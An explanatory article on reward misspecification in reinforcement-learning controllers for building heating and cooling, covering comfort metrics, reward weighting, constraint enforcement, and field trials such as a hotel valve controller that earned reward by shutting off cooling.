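# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning controllers for real buildings

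## How a learning controller runs a building, and how its reward can be wrong

Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) equipment controls a building's indoor climate. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* that HVAC causes about 15% of global greenhouse gas emissions. Engineers usually write the rules for running this equipment by hand. Reinforcement learning (RL) can replace or steer those rules. An RL controller receives a number, the reward, after each action and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. In a building, the reward usually balances energy use against comfort.

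A reward is misspecified when the controller's written objective, including its constraints and the measurements behind it, doesn't match what occupants and operators want from the building. The controller can then follow that objective exactly and still leave people cold or wear out a compressor.

### What HVAC control decides

HVAC control works in layers. The bottom layer consists of a valve that sets how much hot water flows through a heating coil, and dampers that set how much outdoor air enters and how much indoor air recirculates. The next layer consists of feedback loops, most often proportional-integral-derivative (PID) loops, which compare a measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and move the valve or damper to close the gap. A third layer chooses the setpoints. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues,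 2026) describes a typical arrangement for a rooftop unit. The valves hold the supply air at 55 °F (about 13 °C) all year, while the heating setpoint for the rooms is 69.8 °F (21 °C) from 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. and 60 °F (about 16 °C) overnight.

Large buildings add a chiller plant, which cools water and pumps it to coils, where it absorbs heat from the air. The plant then releases that heat, usually through outdoor cooling towers. Running the towers harder uses more electricity but returns colder water to the chillers, which then need less. The best balance depends on the weather and on how many machines are running. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two such plants that DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane put under RL control. Trane's rule-based controller, which the trade calls a sequence of operations,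 decided when each machine ran and at what setpoint. It kept a constant setpoint for the water coming from the towers, while the learned controller varied it and on average chose colder water.

This rule-based controller was also the baseline controller, against which the researchers compared the learned one. It stayed on standby throughout. An operator had to flip a switch before the plant would use the learned controller's recommendations. Control returned to the rule-based controller if the learned one broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or found no permitted action.

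A learned controller can attach to this stack at several points. It can retune a PID loop, replace the loop and drive the valve itself, or leave every loop in place and only choose the setpoints, which is called supervisory control. Supervisory control is the most common choice in field tests. Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed real-building tests of RL and of model predictive control (MPC), which uses a model of the building to plan ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. In 39 of 52 residential tests and 109 of 154 commercial tests, the controller chose setpoints. This approach leaves the manufacturer's controls intact, but the equipment may not do exactly what the learned controller planned.

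### State, action, reward and policy in one heated room

In a simple example, a controller adjusts the thermostat once an hour in a single room with a heat pump. The state is the information the controller has when it acts, which includes the indoor and outdoor temperatures, the time, and perhaps a forecast of sunshine. The action is the setpoint it sends to the thermostat for the next hour. The controller receives the reward at the end of that hour, which might be the negative of the electricity cost, minus a penalty if the room was too cold. A policy is the rule that turns any state into an action, and learning means improving that rule.

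*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of nearly this arrangement in an occupied house in Indiana. The thermostat accepted setpoints in half-degree steps, and the occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C otherwise. Suppose it is 5 a.m. and the house is at 18 °C. A policy that counts only the next hour's reward does nothing, since heating now costs money and nobody yet wants 20 °C. The house is then too cold from 6 a.m. until the heat pump can warm it. A policy that starts heating at 5 a.m. gives up some reward in the first hour but avoids the penalty for a cold house in the next.

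RL favours the early start because it maximises the return, a sum over future rewards:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, is part of the objective too, because it makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 and an hourly step, a cold room eight hours from now counts at about 92% of its full weight. If the step is shortened to five minutes and γ stays the same, that cold room counts at about 38%.

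The chiller controller that Luo and colleagues describe worked in five-minute steps. It used a fixed look-ahead instead of discounting, partly because facility managers found that easier to understand. Its state was a list of 50 sensor readings, and its action was a list of 12 settings. At each step it generated up to 100,000 candidate actions and used neural networks to predict the effects of each over the next 15 minutes. It discarded those likely to violate a constraint and usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use. The reward was minus the energy the plant consumed and had no comfort term, so the occupants' needs had to be covered entirely by the constraints.

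### Comfort bands, kelvin-hours and predicted votes

Most written objectives describe comfort as a band of acceptable temperatures, often a wider one when the building is empty. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) simulates a family house with a band centred on 22.5 °C. The band can extend between 0.5 and 3 K (a difference of 1 K equals 1 °C) to either side when people are home, and between 3 and 10 K when they are out. If it extends 1 K when people are home and 4 K when they are out, a living room at 20 °C is inside the band while the house is empty but 1.5 K below it once someone returns.

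The simplest way to score violations is to count the share of time outside the band. If the evening lasts four hours and the room is too cold for two of them, the violation rate is 50%. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, point out that this rate treats a shallow excursion and a deep one alike. Kelvin-hours take in depth as well as time. For a step of length Δt in hours, the violation is

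$$v = \max(0,\; T_{\text{low}} - T,\; T - T_{\text{high}}) \times \Delta t$$

so two hours at 1.5 K below the band make 3 kelvin-hours.

The measure gives one hour at 4 K below the band the same score as four hours at 1 K below, though the person in the room may not find them equally uncomfortable. Averages can also make real discomfort look trivial. Shi and Jones give the example of a budget of 0.02 kelvin-hours per 15-minute step, which is an average violation of 0.08 K. Over a day that adds up to 1.9 kelvin-hours, enough for one hour at nearly two degrees below the band. Averaging over rooms has a similar effect. BOPTEST, a public set of simulated buildings that researchers use to compare controllers, reports discomfort in kelvin-hours per zone, following IBPSA's *Core KPI Specification and Calculation*. If a bedroom in a six-zone house has 6 kelvin-hours of discomfort and the other zones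 have none, the reported figure is 1 kelvin-hour per zone.

A temperature band also ignores everything about comfort except temperature. The predicted mean vote (PMV) estimates how a large group of people would rate their surroundings on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot), given the air and radiant temperatures, humidity, air speed, clothing and activity. The predicted percentage of dissatisfied (PPD) turns that vote into the share of people who would be unhappy. The current international standard for both is ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025). The usual formula is

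$$\text{PPD} = 100 - 95\, e^{-0.03353\,\text{PMV}^4 - 0.2179\,\text{PMV}^2}$$

A PMV of −0.5, halfway between neutral and slightly cool, gives a PPD of about 10%, and a PMV of −1 gives about 26%. Even a neutral room leaves 5% of occupants dissatisfied.

Few buildings measure clothing or activity, so researchers assume values for both. Mulayim and colleagues held them constant, which made PPD a function of indoor temperature alone. The house averaged 19.9 °C under its ordinary thermostat, 19.1 °C under MPC and 18.3 °C under RL, and the average PPD was 7.3%, 9.9% and about 14%, respectively. Practitioners usually accept a PPD of up to 10%. The PPD figures are useful for ranking the three controllers, but with the other inputs fixed, they add little to the temperature readings.

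### Four ways to get the objective wrong

The simplest error is a wrong weight. Suppose it costs 10 cents to keep the room one degree warmer for an hour. If the reward subtracts 5 cents for each degree-hour below the comfort band, the controller does best by letting the room go cold all winter. With a penalty of 15 cents, it does best by heating the room. Both rewards account for energy and comfort, but the first gives comfort too little weight.

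A missing term is harder to spot. A reward based only on energy and temperature doesn't account for the effect on machinery, so a controller may switch a compressor on and off very often if that saves a little power. To prevent this, designers in several of the field papers that Khabbazi and colleagues reviewed rewarded smooth actions, and the chiller plants in the DeepMind trials had a rule against switching chillers on and off more than once every two hours. A reward can also omit humidity and fresh air.

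A reward can also include the right terms but measure one of them poorly. In the Indiana house, the learned controller used the temperature in the return-air duct, while the thermostat used its own sensor in a different place, and neither measured how warm the occupants felt. A PPD that assumes a sweater has the same weakness when the person is wearing a T-shirt. Because the controller maximises the reward it receives, it can score well without improving comfort when the measurement doesn't match how people feel.

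The last kind is a constraint that is wrong or incomplete. Luo and colleagues' controller had to satisfy 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings. Facility managers could tell at once whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to write all their requirements as inequalities. Some of the resulting constraints contradicted each other, so at certain steps no action was permitted. Others were too strict and barred the learned controller from actions that it would have chosen and that the old rule-based controller was taking. The team found both problems by watching the controller run, and worked with Trane to relax the limits. A missing constraint is more dangerous than an overly strict one because it doesn't produce the warning sign of a step with no permitted action.

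These kinds overlap. A forgotten rule about chiller switching is a missing term or a missing constraint, depending on where the designer would have put it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) instead use three categories, which are misweighting, "ontological" errors (a different quantity stands in for the same concept, such as average vehicle speed for commuting time) and errors of scope (the reward covers only part of the domain, such as highways but not side streets). Their misweighting is the wrong weight described here. A poor measurement can belong to either of the other two categories. Using duct temperature in place of comfort is an ontological error, while using a single sensor for a whole floor is an error of scope. They also class a term left out altogether as ontological. Their scheme doesn't cover wrong constraints, because all nine of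 their test cases altered the reward.

Those cases, in simulated traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game, suggest that some kinds of misspecification do more harm than others. The policy did badly on the true objective in one of the four cases of misweighting, three of the four ontological cases and the only case of scope. There were only nine cases, and none involved a building, but they are a reason to examine what a reward measures before debating its weights.

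### Cold rooms with other causes

A room may be cold because the reward was wrong, or because the controller failed to maximise it, the model was inaccurate or the equipment did not carry out commands. One way to tell is to ask whether the room would still have been cold without any of those other failures. If so, the reward is at fault.

Exploration is one such cause, because a learning controller has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict well, and some turn out badly. The chiller controller explored on 5% of its five-minute steps, or about 14 times a day, but it tried only actions that looked promising and that it predicted would stay within limits.

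A controller's learned model of the building can also go wrong. In the Indiana house, the model drifted until its term for sunshine turned negative, so it predicted that sun through the windows would cool the rooms. Commands can fail to arrive too. Network and measurement faults interrupted the RL trial there five times, for a total of about seven days. A lost command does more damage to a learning controller than to a fixed one, because if the log records a setpoint that the thermostat never received, the controller learns from an event that did not happen, which introduces an error into its model. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data.

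The same trial shows how easy it is to misread the cause of a controller's behaviour. On a cold day the RL controller generally kept the house one to two degrees below the occupants' preferred temperature and used 79.4 kWh, against 92.9 kWh on a comparable day under the ordinary thermostat. Mulayim and colleagues attributed this to the weight on discomfort in the reward, but the prices they set in the reward make that explanation hard to believe. The reward charged 3 dollars for each degree-hour away from the preferred temperature, 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and 80 cents per kilowatt of peak demand. The energy saved was worth about 2 dollars, while a full day at one degree too cold would have incurred a 72-dollar penalty. Lower peak demand might have saved a few dollars more, but far less than the penalty, so a controller that maximised this reward would have turned the heat up.

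The likelier explanation is that the controller planned with a second, simpler cost function instead of using the reward directly. It first fitted this function to records of the old thermostat's behaviour, then gradually adjusted it toward the reward. The function's weight on temperature started near zero, jumped on the first day and was still rising when the month ended. The thermostat's own sensor made the problem worse by often shutting the heating off early. A larger penalty in the reward might have sped up the correction, but the trade-off written into the reward already favoured warmth.

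A faulty sensor can cause reward misspecification and other errors at the same time. A thermometer that reads a degree too high corrupts both the reward and the data from which the controller learns its model. The perfect-optimiser test still helps identify the misspecification, because even a flawless controller that relied on the bad reading would leave the room a degree too cold.

### From simulation to real buildings

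Research on RL for buildings began in the early 2000s and grew mostly in simulation, where a cold room harms nobody and a year of weather takes minutes to run. Khabbazi and colleagues found 2,892 papers on MPC and RL for HVAC, of which only 4% were field demonstrations. Fewer of those demonstrations used RL than MPC. RL was first tested in a commercial building in 2006, at a research station in Iowa, and not again until 2016. By the time of the review, 11 papers had reported a total of 20 RL tests in commercial buildings, and three had reported tests in residential ones.

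Google applied RL to cooling a live data centre. Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) report in *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* that the controller learned to regulate a server floor within a few hours. The two plants in the later DeepMind work were harder to control because cooling demand in a commercial building varies with occupancy. Each of those trials ran for three months. Homes have had less attention. Mulayim and colleagues counted 43 days of earlier residential trials across four studies, with 30 of those days in a single study, before adding a month of their own.

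Khabbazi and colleagues write that in every RL field paper they reviewed, researchers trained the controller in a simulator first. Mulayim and colleagues list an exception in their comparison table, a trial in a Belgian test room where the controller learned from 15 days of direct interaction. Training in a simulator spares occupants the worst of the controller's early mistakes, but designers often then settle the reward using simulated occupants, without complaints from real people. Many of the trials that followed were too short or too loosely controlled to show what the reward had left out.

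Researchers disagree about how to define a better objective. Some think a single weighted reward is enough if someone chooses the weight between energy and discomfort carefully and changes it when it proves wrong. Others would remove comfort and safety from the reward and impose them as constraints, so that energy savings cannot offset a cold room. A third group thinks the controller should learn the objective from records of the building's past operation and from what occupants do and report, because nobody can write it down correctly in advance.

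## The case for a single weighted reward

Energy use and discomfort are measured in different units, so a controller that trades one against the other needs an exchange rate. The most common approach is to include that rate in the reward. The designer multiplies discomfort by a weight, adds energy use, and uses the negative of the sum as the reward.

A weighted sum always leaves the controller with a usable action. It gives every amount of discomfort a penalty, so the controller can still pick the action with the best total when nothing can keep the room comfortable. A controller with a strict temperature limit needs a separate rule for times when no action can meet the limit. The house that Liebeskind and colleagues simulated has heating but no cooling, and a run can start with the room already outside its temperature band, so no controller could meet the limit at every step. In the DeepMind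 trials, the chiller plants sometimes had no permitted action.

The designer also needs only power and temperature readings to calculate the reward, not equations for how heat moves through the walls. *PIRS* (Zaregarizi and Yavari, 2026) argues for using RL in buildings partly because it needs no explicit model. The advantage is smaller in practice, because designers nearly always train the controller in a simulator, which is itself a model. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (Boitel and Zhang, 2026) argues that RL offers little over MPC if the simulator has to be calibrated as carefully as an MPC model.

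Since the sum is a single number, any standard RL algorithm can maximise it, and MPC can use it as an objective. Liebeskind and colleagues gave one weighted objective to MPC and two RL algorithms, and all three produced similar curves of energy use against discomfort. The owner can pick a point on the curve by changing the weight. A care home, for example, might pay for more warmth than a warehouse would. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) found that a large enough weight in MPC reproduces a constraint almost exactly.

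Some field evidence also exists. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to balance comfort and energy in a simulated copy of a real house, then ran it in the occupied house for part of a heating season without further training. It kept indoor temperatures within the prescribed limits by adjusting the heat pump's water temperature and the underfloor heating valves. The study covered one house and tested whether the controller met limits its designers had set, which is easier than finding the trade-off the occupants would have chosen.

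### The standard formula

Researchers often use the linear reward built into Sinergym, a Python toolkit that connects RL algorithms to the building simulator EnergyPlus. For one room it is

$$r_t = -\,\omega\,\lambda_P\,P_t \;-\; (1-\omega)\,\lambda_C\,\big[\max(0,\,T_{\text{low}}-T_t)+\max(0,\,T_t-T_{\text{up}})\big]$$

Here P is the power that the HVAC equipment draws, in watts, and T is the indoor temperature. The term in square brackets is how far T is outside the comfort band, and it is zero inside the band. The weight ω, between 0 and 1, applies to energy, and 1 − ω applies to comfort. The constants λ_P and λ_C bring the two terms to a similar size, since a building may draw thousands of watts but its temperature is rarely more than a few degrees outside the band. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) uses this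 form with a band of 20 to 26 °C and sums the violations across eight zones.

Dividing the coefficient on comfort by the coefficient on power gives the exchange rate:

$$\frac{(1-\omega)\,\lambda_C}{\omega\,\lambda_P}\ \text{watt-hours per kelvin-hour}$$

This is the most energy the controller should use to avoid one kelvin-hour of violation. If λ_C is 1 and λ_P is 0.0001, the limit is 10 kWh when ω is 0.5, 1.1 kWh when it is 0.9, and 0.1 kWh when it is 0.99. An owner adjusting ω in equal steps would see small changes in the trade-off near the middle of its range and large ones near the ends. Multiplying λ_P by nine has the same effect on the limit as raising ω from 0.5 to 0.9.

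*An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) defends the linear form as the most even-handed choice, because ω alone then determines the preference between energy and comfort. That holds only if the scaling constants are right, and they are easy to overlook. In a simulated data centre, *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) sets ω to 0.5, but its reward also multiplies the temperature term by 0.005 and the power term by 1. It divides power by a maximum value and temperature deviation by another constant, so a deviation as large as that constant gets the same penalty as running the equipment at 0.5% of maximum power. The trade-off between energy and temperature therefore can't be worked out from ω alone, and whether the penalty for overheating is too small depends on the size of the temperature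 constant.

### The shape of the comfort penalty

How the penalty grows with the size of a violation affects which violations the controller most strongly avoids. For example, it determines whether a room that is 4 K outside its band for one hour incurs a larger penalty than a room that is 1 K outside for four hours.

| Penalty for each hour | 1 K outside for 4 hours | 4 K outside for 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
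| Linear: the deviation | 4 | 4 |
| Quadratic: the deviation squared | 4 | 16 |
| Fixed: 1 for any violation | 4 | 1 |

The fixed penalty depends only on the number of hours in violation, so a deeper violation doesn't increase it. If the controller can't avoid a violation, it does best to keep it short, however deep it gets.

A linear penalty also grows with how far the temperature is outside the band. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses one partly because every extra degree changes the reward, which gives the controller a steady signal about which direction is better. However, a linear penalty can make the controller heat all the way up to the band or not at all, as in the earlier example of 5-cent and 15-cent penalties.

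A quadratic penalty leads to a compromise between those extremes. Let heating cost c cents per degree-hour and let the penalty be q times the squared deviation d. Letting the room sit d degrees below the band saves cd cents an hour and incurs qd² cents in penalties, so the cheapest deviation is

$$d = \frac{c}{2q}$$

With c at 10 and q at 5, the controller keeps the room 1 K below the band. It doesn't heat the room all the way to the band because the first fraction of a degree of violation adds almost no penalty. A designer who wants the band's lower edge to be a real minimum would do better with a linear penalty and a large weight, or would have to set the band higher than the temperature people need.

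The comfort penalty is zero anywhere inside the band, which is called a dead band. Only energy use matters there, so in winter the reward is highest when the room stays at the lower edge. *Building2Building* (2026), a benchmark for testing controllers across many buildings, instead applies a quadratic penalty to any distance from a target temperature. This pulls the room toward the target but uses somewhat more energy than a band would.

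*Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (2024) adds a Gaussian term, a bell curve centred on the target temperature, to a trapezoid term that is flat within the band and slopes away outside. Near the target, where the trapezoid is flat, the Gaussian term rewards small improvements. Far from the target, the Gaussian term is nearly flat, but the trapezoid's slope still rewards the controller for moving back towards the band. Sinergym also offers an exponential penalty, which *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms* rejected because it makes temperature deviations count for more than increases in power.

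A designer can measure comfort by predicted mean vote (PMV) instead of temperature. Zaregarizi and Yavari score comfort as 1 − |PMV|/3, which gives 1 to a neutral room and 0 to one at either end of the scale. They compared this reward with three others over a simulated year in five homes, each with an air conditioner and a battery. Compared with a rule-based controller, electricity cost rose 15% with the PMV reward, 11% with a hand-designed temperature penalty, 40% with a cruder temperature penalty, and 35% with a reward for saving energy alone.

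These results are weak evidence about the value of PMV as a comfort measure. The simulator didn't provide indoor air temperature, so Zaregarizi and Yavari used the outdoor temperature instead. A controller can't affect the outdoor temperature, and a reward term that its actions can't affect makes no difference to which policy is best. The controller with the energy-only reward used 20% more electricity than the rules did, while the PMV version used 8% more. A controller that had fully maximised the energy-only reward would not have used more electricity than one that also had other goals. Limited training is a better explanation for the gaps than the definition of comfort, since each controller had only 50,000 steps, which Zaregarizi and Yavari describe as an early stage of learning.

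### Occupancy, weather and different buildings

Comfort doesn't matter in an empty office, so many rewards apply an occupancy mask, which sets the comfort penalty to zero when people are out. *Quantifying the Energy Floor* (2026) describes a reward whose comfort term is zero in unoccupied periods, whatever the temperature. Boitel and Zhang likewise let the temperature drift without penalty when occupancy is low. Liebeskind and colleagues instead widen the comfort band, so an empty house still incurs a penalty if it gets cold enough. If the schedule is wrong, a full mask leaves the discomfort of a night cleaner or a Saturday tenant out of the score. It also leaves out the risk of a pipe freezing.

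*Quantifying the Energy Floor* also shows that a set of weights can be hard to interpret. Its default reward weights comfort at 0.2, energy cost at 0.4 and carbon emissions at 0.4, with each term scaled to a maximum size of 1. Energy cost and carbon usually rise together, so consumption effectively counts twice. If both rise in proportion to output, running the equipment at a quarter of its capacity incurs the same penalty as the worst possible comfort score. The trained controller still recorded no comfort violations at a cost of 37.18 dollars a day, so this weighting did no visible harm in that simulated building. The result might have been worse in a building that needed more than a quarter of its equipment's capacity to stay comfortable.

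A fixed weight can also fail when the weather changes. Heat pumps become less efficient as it gets colder outside, so the same degree of warmth takes more electricity. If the cost of a degree-hour rises from 10 to 20 cents in a cold spell, it exceeds a linear penalty of 15 cents, and the controller stops heating when occupants need it most. Wang, Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), in *An environment-adaptive SAC-based HVAC control of single-zone residential and office buildings*, let the weights vary with outdoor temperature. The designer can then raise the discomfort penalty in extreme weather, but has to choose a whole curve instead of one number.

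Moving a reward to another building raises a similar problem, because a large office uses far more energy than a small house and the energy term would swamp the comfort term. *Building2Building* divides each term by a constant that depends on the type of building and on how well a baseline policy performs there:

$$r_t = -\frac{1}{Z\,\tau_T}\sum_{z=1}^{Z}\big(T_z-T_z^{\text{target}}\big)^2-\frac{w_E}{\tau_E}\,E_t$$

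Z is the number of zones, E is energy use per square metre, and τ_T and τ_E are the two constants. A single weight w_E can then represent roughly the same trade-off in every building. However, the method makes the reward depend on the quality of the baseline. If τ_T reflects the baseline's typical temperature error, a building with poor existing control gets a large τ_T, and each degree of discomfort is penalised less than in a well-run building.

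Boitel and Zhang replay each training episode with a fixed-setpoint PID controller and score the learned controller relative to that run, so that a mild week or a well-insulated building doesn't inflate the score. In one test the learned controller cut total cost by 70.4% compared with the fixed setpoint. The cost is in euros, but it combines electricity, discomfort and a charge for running equipment at its limits, so the figure isn't an energy saving. A controller could reach 70.4% by saving electricity or by keeping people warmer, so an owner deciding whether to install one would need the separate amounts.

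### Penalties for rapid changes

To limit wear, many designers add a penalty for changing the controls quickly. The simplest penalty is proportional to the difference between the current action and the last one. Moving a valve from 20% to 60% then incurs the same total penalty whether the controller does it at once or over four steps. A logarithmic penalty grows more slowly as the change gets bigger, so it penalizes one large move less than several small ones that add up to the same change. This discourages frequent small adjustments.

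*ADAPT* (2026) tried both a logarithmic penalty, weighted by 5, and a linear one, weighted by 3, alongside an energy coefficient of 20. It set all three values by experiment. *Higher-Order Action Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found energy benefits from smoother HVAC control, but reports that the penalties need separate tuning in each domain and that choosing them systematically is still an open problem. If the penalty is too small, the compressor keeps switching on and off, and if it is too large, the controller reacts slowly when a meeting room fills up.

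These additions weaken the argument that an owner can simply choose the trade-off. A reward with two terms needs only one weight, and its meaning is fairly clear. Once the reward also includes penalties for movement, actuator limits, carbon and peak demand, the owner has to decide how many valve movements are equivalent to a kelvin-hour, and few people have a view on that.

### Choosing weights by trial

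Liebeskind and colleagues cite a December 2025 review in *Energy and Buildings*, E. Togashi's *Reward function design in reinforcement learning for HVAC Control*, which found 68 reward structures in 79 studies, with weights chosen by trial and error. Zaregarizi and Yavari report from the same review that most of these formulations suit one specific problem and rarely transfer to other building types or climates.

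This variety makes results hard to compare, since a controller that saves 20% with one reward may have been penalized much less for discomfort than a controller that saves 10% with another. The variety doesn't prove that the weights were wrong. Trial and error is a reasonable way to set a weight if someone checks the outcome against what the occupants want. In simulation, though, the designer usually judges the outcome from a chart of temperatures and energy use.

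The basic effect of a weight is predictable. *A Comparison of Classical and Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for HVAC Control* (2023) trained one algorithm with energy weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The higher weight reduced energy use but left the temperature outside the comfort zone more often. The paper recommends a low energy weight where temperature limits are strict, as in data centres.

The size of the effect is much harder to guess. Liebeskind and colleagues tried twelve discomfort weights between 0.02 and 2. At the low end, the best policy was never to heat, and the house accumulated 2,390 kelvin-hours of violation in two weeks, an average of about 7 K outside the band. Most of the change in energy use came at weights between 0.05 and 0.4. MPC started heating at a weight between 0.07 and 0.11, partly because its horizon was only 24 hours, while the two RL controllers started at lower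 weights. A designer who copied a weight from an RL paper into an MPC controller could therefore end up with a controller that never heats the house.

Changing the weight later can also require retraining. MPC plans afresh at every step, so it can use a new weight immediately, but a standard RL policy has the old weight built into what it learned. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) trained its policies with an energy weight of 0.1, then rescored them at other weights instead of retraining them. As the energy weight increased, the default control strategy eventually scored better than RL. RL might still have won if it had been trained with the higher weight, but an owner who changes the weight in the performance report without retraining the controller may be running a policy that is worse than the rules it replaced.

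### A closed valve and a flat penalty

A reward with a reasonable weight can still fail because of the shape of its terms. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) reports two examples from the development of a controller for a hotel's chilled-water cooling valves. Neither failure affected guests, because the controller has so far run only in shadow mode, in which the system records its recommendations without carrying them out.

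Every five minutes the controller chooses how far to open each valve, from 0 to 100%. Its reward is

$$R_t = w_c\,C_t + w_e\,E_t - c_s\,\frac{|a_t-a_{t-1}|}{\Delta_{\max}} - w_v\,\frac{a_t}{100}$$

The last two terms charge for moving the valve and for having it open. The comfort term C is 0 when the temperature is within 0.5 °C of its target and falls to −1 at an error of 2 °C. The energy term E compares consumption e with a target e*:

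$$E_t=\begin{cases}-\alpha\,(e-e^*) & \text{if } e\ge e^*\\[2pt] +\beta\,(e^*-e) & \text{if } e<e^*\end{cases}$$

The second line was meant as a bonus for using less than the target. But the easiest way to use less is to close the valve and stop cooling, and Ali and colleagues found that the controller could earn reward this way while comfort collapsed.

The effect is easy to reproduce with the deployed controller's weights, which are 0.4 for comfort and 0.6 for energy, and with α at 1.5, its value for most equipment. Suppose consumption runs from 0 to 1, the target is 0.3, and keeping the room comfortable takes 0.6. This example omits the two valve penalties, which would only favour closing the valve. The comfortable room scores −0.6 × 1.5 × 0.3, or −0.27 per step. With β at 1, a closed valve earns a bonus of 0.18 and loses 0.4 for the worst comfort score, for a total of −0.22, so the controller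 scores higher by letting the room overheat.

Ali and colleagues fixed this by setting β to zero, so that using less than the target earns no reward. In the example, the closed valve now scores −0.4, lower than the comfortable room. They also removed the energy term altogether for fan-coil units, the small units that cool individual rooms.

The second failure comes from the floor on the comfort term, which scores a room −1 whether it is 2 °C or 5 °C too warm. In a training run for a second hotel, the controller spent between 11% and 51% of its steps more than 2 °C from the target, where a small improvement in temperature didn't change the comfort score. If the controller opens the valve for five minutes and cools the room from 5 to 4.9 °C above target, the comfort score stays at −1, while the penalties for energy use and for the open valve apply immediately.

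A perfect optimiser could still choose to cool an overheated room. If two hours of cooling would bring the room back within 2 °C, the better scores afterwards would count at about 62% of their full value under the discount factor of 0.98 that Ali and colleagues used. But a learning controller has to discover that benefit by trying a long run of actions that each seem to lower its score. Much of the harm from the flat penalty therefore comes from making learning harder, though it also treats a very hot room as no worse than a moderately hot one.

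The floor also limits how much the first fix can achieve, because it caps the discomfort penalty while the energy penalty can keep rising. On a hotter day, keeping the same room comfortable might take 0.8 instead of 0.6. The energy penalty is then 0.45 per step, while the penalty for total discomfort is still only 0.4, so keeping the valve closed again earns the higher reward, even with β at zero.

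Ali and colleagues report no fix for the flat penalty, and the reward they give for the deployed controller still reaches its floor at a temperature error of 2 °C. A penalty that kept rising past that point, even slowly, would give the controller an incentive to cool a very hot room step by step. It would also make extreme scores larger. Their learning method relies on a known maximum reward to limit its estimates of future return, so they would have to set a new maximum at some higher temperature error.

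## The case for putting comfort and safety in constraints

A weighted reward trades off discomfort against energy use, so a large enough energy saving can always justify a cold room. Supporters of constraints think some requirements shouldn't be traded away, such as fresh air in a crowded classroom or enough heat to keep the pipes from freezing. In *Energy-Efficient Control of a Building HVAC System using Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Devraj and colleagues extend this to indoor temperature and humidity in general. They consider keeping both within set limits the controller's primary job, and saving energy secondary.

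Limits are also easier for people to give an engineer than penalty values. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to obtain penalty values for the limits on their chiller plants. A facility manager can say that the chilled water shouldn't get warmer than 45 °F (about 7 °C), but has probably never thought about how many kilowatt-hours it is worth using to avoid an hour at 46 °F. Shi and Jones similarly complain that in MPC a penalty weight affects violations only indirectly, so a resident can't use it to state how much discomfort is acceptable.

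A large enough weight in MPC reproduces a constraint almost exactly, so the two approaches can produce similar behaviour. The difference is that somebody has to supply an exchange rate between energy and discomfort for a weight, and a limit for a constraint.

### Ways to enforce a limit

Designers have several ways to enforce a limit, and some give much stronger guarantees than others.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
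|---|---|---|
| Action bounds | Every command stays within its range | The requirement concerns the command itself |
| Filtering by predicted outcome | The model predicts no violation from the chosen action | Accurate predictions, and at least one candidate that passes |
| Projection | The same, while staying as close as possible to the learned policy's choice | A model that can turn the limit into a set of permitted actions |
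| Lagrangian training | Average violations near a target | A reachable target, and conditions like those in training |
| Fallback to the old controller | A breach or a missing action ends the learned controller's turn | Working sensors, and an old controller that can recover |

Action bounds give the strongest guarantee because the controller can check a command before sending it. Raman and colleagues bound the airflow, the share of outdoor air and two air temperatures, as well as how fast each can change. The minimum airflow comes partly from a ventilation standard, so the controller can't save energy by cutting fresh air below it.

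Room temperature and humidity aren't commands, however, so Raman and colleagues had to encourage those limits through penalties in the reward, even though the limits were supposed to take priority over energy use. The first time step outside the limits incurs a small penalty, and each further step incurs a larger one. These penalties replace the energy term for that step, so while the room stays outside the limits, the controller gains no reward by using less power.

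The Indiana house also had an action bound. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), another write-up of that trial, reports that neither the learned controller nor MPC could choose a setpoint below 17 °C, and it credits this floor with keeping the house from ever reaching unsafe temperatures. The floor applied only to the setpoint, however, so a failed heat pump could still have left the house colder. It also did little for comfort, because the occupants wanted 20 °C during the day and the controller could still choose a setpoint up to three degrees lower.

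To enforce a limit on an outcome at every step, the controller needs a model that predicts the effect of each action. A filter tests a list of candidate actions and discards those predicted to violate the limit. Projection replaces the single action that a learned policy outputs with the nearest permitted action. If the policy would open a heating valve to 20% and the model predicts that the room needs at least 35%, projection sets the valve to 35%.

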